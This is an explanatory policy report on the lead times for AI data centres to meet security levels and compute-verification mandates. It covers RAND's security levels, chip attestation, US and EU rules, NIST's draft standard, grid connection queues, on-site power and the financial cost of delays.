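# How long it would take to meet compute-verification and secure data centre requirements for AI

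## What would a mandate ask for, and when does the clock start?

A government could impose security and compute-verification requirements on the data centres where companies train and run AI. A security requirement would oblige the owner to keep out attackers, even foreign intelligence services. A compute-verification requirement would oblige the owner to let an outsider check where the AI chips are and what the owner uses them for. Complying with either could require new buildings, power supply and hardware, as well as vetted staff and official approval, and some of that work can't start until other parts are finished.

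### What an AI data centre contains

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, which stand in racks a little over two metres tall. One widely used rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors for training or running AI models. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the power draw of that rack's processors at over 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack commonly uses in a data centre without AI. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat towards large cooling units outdoors. Epoch AI's definition of IT equipment includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors, storage and links inside each server, and the switches and management computers that connect the servers. The site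 also needs backup generators and a grid connection or its own power plant, often both.

Computers account for most of the cost of building an AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. A gigawatt is roughly the average power use of the city of Seattle. An owner who has to wait for approval before using a finished site therefore also has to leave very expensive chips idle.

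An attacker would most want to steal the model weights from such a site, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singles them out because they embody all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. Reported training costs were already $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who copies the weights can skip the training and needs only the model's general structure, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it.

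The chips also matter to a government because they are physical objects that an inspector can count, and the largest AI projects need a great many of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) confines its proposals to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which would exclude smaller users. Sites on that scale are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. They are also hard to secure. According to Epoch AI's guide, building a gigawatt site can involve thousands of people from several organisations, and vetting them all is difficult.

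### Keeping attackers out and letting a checker see in

A checker may want to know where a chip is, who has it, or what that party does with it, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sorts methods by which of these they establish. For an international agreement, Baker and colleagues say the checker has to confirm both that the uses an owner declares comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Continuous checking requires devices on or near the chips, and most of those devices still need development.

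The two kinds of requirement share a good deal of equipment. One example is attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, software or state. A secure site needs this so that only approved software runs near the model weights, and a checker could use it as evidence of what ran. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for the most secure sites, calls for attestation, tamper protection for chips and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights.

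Tamper protection also serves both purposes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, along with a second, trusted processor, in an enclosure that wipes the secrets inside if someone tries to open it. The second processor could also certify a claim such as "this model took less than a given amount of computing to train" without revealing the exact figure. At the edge of the site, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a group of chips, which gives an auditor raw evidence of how the owner used them. This scheme has to monitor the same cables that a security team has to protect.

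Still, a site could meet the security requirement and fail the verification one, or the reverse. For security, only the owner has to trust the site's equipment, but for verification the checker has to trust it too, and the two may be rival states. A monitoring device could also leak the model weights, so Baker and colleagues want such devices to be extensively vetted and tightly constrained. An agreement might also require inspectors to confirm that a site is as secure as its owner says. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that it may be easy to check whether a data centre can prevent the theft of chips, but harder to check whether it can protect weights, which requires much higher security.

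### RAND's five security levels

"Secure" needs a definition before anyone can estimate how long it takes to get there. Most discussion uses the five levels that RAND set out in 2024, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop:

- **Security Level 1 (SL1)** can likely thwart amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who send the same crude attack to everyone.
- **SL2** can likely thwart most professional opportunists, who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
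- **SL3** can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- **SL4** can likely thwart most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the most capable of which can run more than 100 of them a year.
- **SL5** could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, meaning the handful on which they concentrate their resources.

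Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and the effort rises steeply. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires the stored weights to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. In mid-2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected some of the measures to take years. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed a lot about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, wrote in a later proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that no existing facility could both make full use of the most capable AI systems and defend them against such an operation.

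The framework is still in use. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to protect research know-how. The same month, the agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security by NIST, the US standards agency, included talks on SL3 and SL5 (NIST, 2026). But RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a law that only said "reach SL5" would not give builders a specification to follow.

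### Lead times and the critical path

The lead time of an item is the time from ordering or starting it to having it ready for use. Lead times differ greatly between a new build, which is a data centre that meets the requirement from the start, and a retrofit, which is a change to a site, server or chip already in use. Some retrofits are very quick. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments on 7 August 2026 because of early evidence that the model had dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to models of that class fell by a further 59 per cent, and other models took up most of the difference. Rules about where a model may run can apparently take effect within days. Changes to walls, power lines and the internal design of chips take longer, and the draft by Thiergart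 and colleagues focuses on measures that an owner has to plan years ahead.

Adding up all the lead times would overstate the total, because many tasks can be done at the same time. Project planners instead look for the critical path, which sets the earliest possible finish date. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, defines it as the longest path through the sequence of activities. Every other task can slip by some amount, called its float, without delaying the finish.

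In this invented example, a legislature passes a law on day one, and a company wants to open one new data centre that complies. The regulator needs 12 months to write the detailed rule. The grid connection takes 40 months, permits and construction together take 32, and vetting the staff takes 18. Those three tasks can run in parallel. Accreditation, the formal decision that the site meets the standard and may operate, takes 6 months and can begin only when everything else is complete.

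| Task (invented figures) | Duration in months | Timing if all work waits for the rule | Timing if only the grid application starts on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rule | 12 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
| Grid connection | 40 | 12 to 52 | 0 to 40 |
| Permits and construction | 32 | 12 to 44 | 12 to 44 |
| Staff vetting | 18 | 12 to 30 | 12 to 30 |
| Accreditation | 6 | 52 to 58 | 44 to 50 |

The five durations add up to 108 months, but if all work waits for the rule, the site opens after 12 + 40 + 6 = 58 months. The grid connection is on the critical path, but construction could run eight months late without delaying the opening.

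If the company applies for its grid connection on day one, power arrives in month 40, but construction does not finish until month 44, so the total is 44 + 6 = 50 months. Starting the grid work 12 months earlier saves only 8 months because construction has to wait for the rule and now finishes after the power arrives. Getting power even sooner would save nothing. Starting construction on day one as well would cut the total to 46 months, but the company would risk building to a draft that the regulator later changes.

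RAND similarly advises real sites that must move up several security levels within a few years to start the slow measures from the higher levels early, while they work on the lower levels.

### When the clock starts

The 58-month schedule can give different correct answers to "how long?", depending on when the count starts. A legislator who counts from the passage of the law gets 58 months, and a regulator who counts from the final standard gets 46. If the company orders its main electrical equipment in month 24, its contractor can count 34 months from that order to approval. Estimates are hard to interpret, and even harder to compare, unless their starting points are clear.

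For example, the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, wants AI companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Those six months would follow years of preparation, which the task force wants companies to begin now so that the option exists by 2028 or 2029.

### The first site, most capacity or all of it

The end date also depends on whether "compliant" means that the first site has been approved, that most computing capacity is in approved sites, or that all of it is.

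The fastest project in the country determines when the first compliant site is ready. That one site might improve security a lot. A government worried about a single dangerous model needs only one safe place to keep it, provided no less secure copies exist elsewhere, and Nevo suggests that small pilot facilities could also house, in an emergency, models that turn out after training to need protection. A single site helps verification less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control, and by that standard the capacity that matters is whatever nobody is checking.

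Most computing capacity could be in compliant sites fairly soon after the first ones are ready, because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of market data, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. If that growth stays steady and no chips are retired, the total stock also doubles every nine months. So if every chip sold after a certain date went into a compliant site, those sites would hold half of the world's computing power after nine months and 90 per cent after about two and a half years. This calculation is generous, because it assumes that the growth lasts and that compliant buildings have room for all the world's new chips from that date onwards.

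The share of the world's AI computing power that a mandate covers also depends on which companies and countries it applies to. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) Even with full compliance, a mandate that applied only to those three companies could leave about three-quarters of the world's capacity uncovered. Epoch AI also estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

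Bringing all capacity into compliance takes longest, because adding new capacity doesn't make the chips already in old buildings compliant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Their owners would have to retrofit the chips, move them to compliant sites or switch them off, and a checker would first have to find any undeclared chips.

### Why a few years matter

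OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can advance AI research under human supervision. The company says it already had an automated "research intern" by September 2026, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

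Thiergart and colleagues describe a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5, because a state that stole the company's system could speed up its own research. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI reaches that point. As of December 2026, OpenAI's date is 15 months away. If the law in the invented example passed this month, the site would open in October 2031, or in February 2031 with the early grid application.

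## What do current laws, standards and proposals require, and how long do rules take?

The invented schedule allowed 12 months for the regulator to write a detailed rule. As of early December 2026, no US rule requires a commercial AI data centre to withstand theft by a foreign state, and NIST has only begun the technical groundwork for one. Several rules and bills cover who uses AI chips, where the chips are and how owners protect them. Their histories give some idea of how long such a rule might take.

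### Rules already in force

Chinese companies that could not buy the best US chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. The newest binding rule, a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on chip shipments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is lower than the thousands of chips on which Baker and colleagues would focus international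 checks.

The rule introduces a limited, paper-based form of compute verification. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to share that information as a warning sign. Exports of advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need a licence. US-headquartered customers there are exempt, but only if monthly reports list the chips, quantities and end users. The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Commerce had never enforced. The repealed rule included a control on exports of model weights and a scheme for authorising data centres abroad.

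EU law imposes security duties in general terms. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance, asks them to state which attackers they defend against, which should include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. That is closer to SL3 than to SL5. The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive also requires data centre operators to register with a national agency and manage risks more strictly. Senior managers can be personally liable, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI and data center development*.

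Many governments impose such duties by classing data centres as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August proposal to class AI the same way in the United States, with the cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead. The designation would give the AI industry access to federal services and tools.

In January 2025 President Biden signed an order that would have imposed security conditions on companies leasing US federal land for AI data centres. President Trump revoked it that July, in an order meant mainly to speed up permits.

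The Commerce Department can also, without a new law, block or set conditions on deals involving information technology from "foreign adversaries". Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Proposes Expansion Of Information And Communications Technology And Services* lists data hosting and computing services among the areas covered. Commerce could use this power to keep Chinese components out of AI data centres. But the administration shelved restrictions on Chinese hardware for US data centres before a planned summit with China, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026), which cites Reuters. Four months later, Morgan Lewis' *Global data center projects face expanding US national security scrutiny* (2026) found it unclear whether the government still intended to write a rule for data centres.

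### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would create a broader verification requirement. It would direct the US Commerce Department to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that can show whether someone has diverted them to a country such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but lawmakers had not yet released the final text.

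Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the deadlines in the committee's March version:

- Within one year of enactment, Commerce must require a security mechanism on exported chips, using techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment. It must also issue a final rule on reporting suspected diversion or tampering.
- Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms.
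- Within two years of finishing that assessment, it may require them.

If the president signs the bill this month, the first requirement will be due by December 2027, but the stronger one might not come until December 2030. These dates are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. The May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first step and one year for the assessment. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, assumes pressure from the chip industry lengthened these periods. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little in the final negotiations, which suggests the deadlines are still in it.

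The first requirement may also be light, because Commerce could let chip owners meet it with periodic on-site audits. ZDNet Korea reports that companies' existing security practices can count, and that Commerce can waive parts of the Act if they would harm US competitiveness. The Act applies only to chips that go abroad, so it would not cover the large share of AI computing power that stays in the United States. Checking a chip's location also does not show what its owner is using it for.

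Some companies and governments are already acting. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its processors are, although an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

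### NIST's draft on data centre security

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, NIST published a first step, the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and does not appear to have published a later version.

The draft compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides the computing environment into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage, and goes through the threats to them, such as model theft, insiders, and malicious code hidden in the low-level software that starts a server. It then suggests defences:

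- Operators should log what users ask and what models answer, so that they can spot attempts to copy a model.
- Trusted hardware should verify software before it runs.
- A person should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into use.
- Some high-security sites could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves.

Guo and Tomlinson also recommend building testing and compliance checks into a data centre from the earliest stages, partly so that exporters can trust it. Their recommendations are basic and don't include security levels or a pass-or-fail test for sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe them as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

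The draft covers only the computing environment. It says comprehensive security also has to consider the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, but leaves those to a separate initiative. The owner of a new data centre has to settle the perimeter and the building long before the servers arrive, so a company that breaks ground in 2027 may have to do so with no NIST guidance on either.

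Private companies don't have to follow the draft, and wouldn't have to follow a final version either. But voluntary NIST documents often become binding through government contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures. Contractors have to implement it under federal purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The same could happen to SP 800-239. This would not require a new law, but it would bind only companies that want government business. An AI company with government contracts could still avoid the requirements for its most valuable model by keeping it at a site that serves no government customer, unless the contract terms also covered that site.

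### What the existing standards miss

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a site where one company trains its own frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for, but that none were designed for AI training.

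Defenders usually inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but in a training cluster, huge volumes of data pass between the AI chips over links that have no point where defenders could inspect it. Stopping a suspicious training run is also expensive, because the chips sit idle during the investigation.

The standards also do not require extra protection for the most valuable items. During a long training run, a company regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model that let it restart after a crash. A thief who takes a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model, but the foundation finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the systems that store checkpoints. It also worries about the management network, which administrators use to restart and update machines, because an attacker who got in could spread across the whole cluster. Standards for ordinary data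 centres also rarely require enough protection against leaks through radio or electrical emissions, which spy agencies can exploit.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) with input from 21 experts, reaches similar conclusions but emphasises hardware more. It warns that today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against attackers who measure their emissions, and that outside researchers struggle to study the problem because the designs are secret. Attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. However, model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and smuggling them out unnoticed is hard.

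Some of these gaps need research before anyone can write a useful requirement. NIST could already tell owners to restrict access to checkpoints, but it cannot explain how to harden a chip against emissions attacks if nobody has worked that out. IAPS therefore asks governments to fund that research alongside the standard.

### How long rules take

In the usual US sequence, Congress passes a statute, an agency publishes a draft rule, the public comments, and the agency publishes a final rule with a later compliance date. Drafting and negotiation inside the government take most of the time. The comment period is a small part of the total, lasting 60 days for NIST's draft and about as long for a rule on government purchases of Chinese chips.

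| Instrument | Counted from | Step | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain Chinese chips in US government purchases | Statute, December 2022 | Advance notice, May 2024 | 16 |
| | | Proposed rule, February 2026 | 38 |
| | | Ban applies, December 2027 | 60 |
| US supply-chain powers | Presidential order, May 2019 | Interim rule on procedures, January 2021 | 20 |
| EU AI Act | Entry into force, August 2024 | Security duty applies, August 2025 | 12 |
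| Chip Security Act (March 2026 text) | Enactment | First requirement | up to 12 |
| | | Stronger mechanisms | up to 48 |
| US remote-access rule | Publication, November 2026 | Rule takes effect | 0 |
| | | Existing services need a licence, February 2027 | 3 |

The purchasing ban is the slowest of these. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Rule To Prohibit Acquisition Of Semiconductors From China* (2026) reports that regulators asked for preliminary comments in 2024 and proposed a rule only in 2026. Congress fixed the compliance date in the statute, so a late rule leaves contractors less time to prepare. It took 38 months to reach even the proposal stage. If the regulator in the invented example took 38 months instead of 12, the site would open after 76 months instead of 50, even with the early grid application.

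The interim rule came 20 months after the supply-chain order. It set out how Commerce would review deals, according to Mondaq's *Information And Communications Technology And Services Supply Chain Developments*, and was not a standard for data centres. PYMNTS reported in June 2026, seven years after the order, that Commerce had still not completed a rule for data centres.

The remote-access rule took effect three days after companies could first read it, but 22 months after the publication of the rule it replaced. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 16 November as the date BIS filed it for public inspection. Commerce had published the earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce it.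 In March 2026 the department also withdrew a draft rule on worldwide permits for AI chips, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

The government could probably issue a data centre security rule just as suddenly in an emergency, but the date of compliance would still depend on how long the work on site takes.

A rule takes longer if it has to refer to a standard that doesn't exist yet. NIST is writing overlays for AI systems, meaning documents that adapt the general measures in SP 800-53 to a particular use. It published the concept paper in August 2025, and NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for finishing the whole series, if resources allow. The series would then take 17 to 28 months from concept paper to final text. If NIST started an overlay for AI data centres in January 2027,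 at the same pace it would finish between June 2028 and May 2029, after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

### Whether to wait for a full standard

Waiting for a dedicated standard has some advantages. A company that builds to temporary rules may have to rebuild when the permanent ones arrive, and some measures written for ordinary data centres may be unworkable in a training cluster. If the government required inspection of all internal traffic, for example, owners would have to slow their chips down or seek an exemption. A single standard would also let insurers, customers and foreign governments check data centres against the same requirements. IAPS wants such a standard but doesn't recommend waiting until every part is ready. It proposes starting with current best practice and later adding levels that protect against the most capable states.

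The Foundation for American Innovation suggests a quicker start, in which owners would adopt the strictest set of measures in NIST's existing SP 800-53B, a companion to the general catalogue, and document where AI equipment needs something different. In the meantime they would restrict access to checkpoints, isolate the management network and plan their response to incidents such as weight theft. Contractors and government assessors already know these measures, so an interim overlay of this kind could probably go into contracts much sooner than a new standard.

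Waiting for a dedicated standard is expensive because the industry is growing so quickly. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, about 84 per cent of the stock in use after a two-year wait will have been installed without that standard to follow. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be added later at all.

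An interim overlay therefore seems the better choice for networks, software and access, where owners can revise most measures later at modest cost. It would help less with the building, which is harder to change and which NIST's draft leaves out. A government that needs rules quickly could take requirements for walls and shielding from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's existing directive for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets.

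## How long do siting, permits and power take for a new data centre?

A company needs somewhere to build before it can meet rules about walls and shielding. A large AI data centre in the United States needs land, permits from several levels of government and a great deal of electricity. The developer can pursue most of these at the same time, but the electricity often arrives last.

### Permits before construction

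Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper by an AI company that wants faster approvals, counts six main types of permit, with land-use and environmental permits at each of the federal, state and local levels. The data centre, a power plant that serves it and a new power line can each need separate permits. A developer generally needs all of them before construction begins, but the utility can work on approving the grid connection during construction.

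*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives waiting times for grid connections, mostly from the International Energy Agency. The table combines these with Anthropic's figures for the other steps and with the legal time limit for air permits.

| Step | Who decides | What the developer submits | Time in the United States |
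|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county, sometimes the state | Application for zoning or a site plan | Can take several years |
| Federal environmental review | Federal agency that provides land, money or a permit | Information on the project's likely effects | Can take several years |
| Air permit for generators | Usually a state regulator | Expected emissions and controls | Up to a year for a major source, under the Clean Air Act |
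| Grid connection for the data centre | Local utility and regional grid operator | Location, power needed and a deposit | Typically 1 to 3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| New long-distance power line | State utility commissions | Route and evidence of need | Over 10 years on average, including construction |

A developer can apply for zoning, environmental and air permits in parallel, so when construction can start depends on the slowest permit. A local utility usually also has to agree to supply cooling water and take the waste water.

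Developers can avoid some steps by choosing a site carefully. Federal environmental review applies only if a federal agency must make a decision, such as whether to lease out land or allow work in a wetland. Land already zoned for industry may not need rezoning. The long ranges in the table therefore describe difficult sites better than the sites experienced developers pick.

Anthropic expects construction of a gigawatt-scale site to take up to two years, and says many of the approvals take at least that long on average. On those figures, a company that applied for its permits this month would break ground in December 2028 and open in December 2030. The fastest projects have taken much less time, and Anthropic has an interest in stressing the delays. But a company that needs a site with unusual security features may be less free to choose a location where permits and power are easy to get.

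Anthropic proposed building data centres on land leased from the Defense and Energy Departments, where state and local zoning rules would not apply. These projects would need a federal environmental review, so Anthropic also proposed a "programmatic" review, in which agencies study the typical effects of data centres once and reuse the results. Neither a federal lease nor President Trump's July 2025 order on faster permits would shorten the queue for a grid connection, so the most useful federal sites are those already near high-capacity power lines.

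### Waiting for a grid connection

One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and few grids have that much to spare in one place. A developer first tells the utility where the site is and how much power it needs. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new site on it to find which lines or substations would overload. The developer and the utility agree on who pays for the upgrades, and crews must build them before the site can draw its full power.

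Grid connection studies take a long time partly because so many developers request connections they may never use. *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports that requests had reached more than 438,000 megawatts by mid-2026, about five times the grid's record demand. Nearly 90 per cent came from data centres. Each request can change the results for the others, so ERCOT decided to study large users in groups, starting with Batch Zero.

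*Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) reports that most projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter Batch Zero. That is $50 million for a gigawatt site. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 others, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A serious developer should therefore face less competition than the size of the queue suggests.

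Waits for a grid connection vary a lot by location. The table gives a usual range of one to three years for the United States, but the average wait in California is three years, and waits can reach seven in Northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centres. In the invented schedule earlier, the grid connection took 40 months. If the company applied on day one but had to wait seven years, its site would open after 84 + 6 = 90 months instead of 50.

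Waiting for equipment can delay a connection even after the utility has approved it. Large transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level customers can use, now take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the wait was one year before the Covid-19 pandemic. Makers build each large transformer to order, so a developer has to settle the electrical design early to get a place in the queue. Ordering during the grid study saves time, but the transformer may not suit the final plan.

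The grid also needs new power plants to supply these sites, and those plants have their own approval queue. Plants of more than 20 megawatts seeking approval in 2024 faced a median wait of 30 months, then took another 35 months to begin commercial operation. These times seem to be getting shorter. The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026) quotes an official at FERC, the federal energy regulator, who said connecting a power plant takes 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst.

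PJM, the largest US grid operator, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, has added a faster process for connecting large power plants to the grid. It has taken applications since 31 July 2026 and aims to sign a connection agreement within ten months, according to The Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks* (2026). PJM accepts only about ten requests a year, and the plant still has to be built after the agreement is signed.

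### Generating power on site

Many developers avoid the wait by installing their own power plant, usually a group of gas turbines or gas engines, an approach known as behind-the-meter power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that buying and installing such a plant takes one to two years in the United States and can cut the time to first operation by a year or more.

xAI uses roughly 460 megawatts of gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, relied on turbines for part of its initial phase and had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months, compared with the Carnegie report's estimate of 24 months for a representative US project. Abilene also had a favourable location and a developer in a hurry, so the turbines may not explain all of the 11-month difference.

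On-site power saves the most time where the grid queue is longest. At the hypothetical site with a seven-year queue, having on-site power within 24 months would bring the opening forward from month 90 to month 50. With a three-year queue it would save no time, because construction would still finish last.

Generating power on site also requires extra approvals. Most large sites already need air permits for their backup generators, but turbines that run all day emit far more and so usually face a stricter review. Anthropic notes that states generally require a separate approval for a power plant that isn't connected to the grid. In Texas, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, although it may still have to register with the state utility commission, according to ERCOT (2026).

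The supply of turbines may soon limit this route. Industry analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large turbines, of about 50 megawatts or more, now take two to three years or longer to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but a gigawatt site would need many of them, and contractors have little experience of running that much on-site power. Fuel and maintenance also make on-site power more expensive than grid electricity in most places. Most operators therefore treat it as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready.

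A mandate that made many companies build new sites at the same time would lengthen the queue for turbines. The first few compliant sites could probably get on-site power within two years, but most of the industry might have to wait longer.

### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of an illustrative 100-megawatt AI data centre, which is large but no longer big enough to train the most advanced AI models. They compared the effect of delays with the effect of other problems that could occur over the data centre's life. They assumed a life of 12 years and included a resale value.

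| Change for a US site | Loss in value over its life |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |

The one-year loss is about 5.5 per cent of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion. A full site of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month, so a year's lost revenue would be about $2.4 billion. The modelled loss is much smaller because the owner also spends money later and still gets a full working life from the chips, so the owner mostly loses the benefit of earning the money sooner.

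The exact figure depends on strong demand for AI, with customers paying $10 an hour for each GB200, Nvidia's combined chip unit, and using 70 per cent of the capacity. A 5 per cent change in steady revenue would change the site's value by about 8.5 per cent, more than a year's delay would. Still, developers have a clear reason to accept expensive on-site power if it lets them open early.

The model may understate the cost of delays caused by a mandate. When the grid connection is late, the owner can often postpone delivery of the chips, but an owner waiting for accreditation already has them on site. The six-month accreditation in the invented schedule could therefore cost a 100-megawatt site more than $353 million. Approving the site in stages would reduce that loss by letting some chips run earlier.

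### Federal rules on connecting large sites

States have traditionally controlled how customers connect to the grid, and the rules vary by utility. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for users that need more than 20 megawatts, as POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) describes. FERC chose a regional approach, and on 18 June 2026 it ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. The order does not cover ERCOT, the Texas operator, because the Texas grid is largely outside federal control.

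FERC's orders did not change any operator's terms of service, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. The operators submitted their proposals in November, 13 months after the Energy Department's request, and the public could still comment on them at the start of December.

PJM's proposal, the most ambitious, would study new data centres and new power plants together in a 12-month process, which PJM says should be twice as fast as the current one. But The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expects to open the first application window only in late November 2027. The first studies would then finish around the end of 2028, and any grid upgrades would come after that. FERC might also reject the plan. Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load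 interconnection plan* (2026) reports that in October FERC turned down most of an earlier PJM proposal, partly because it intruded on states' powers.

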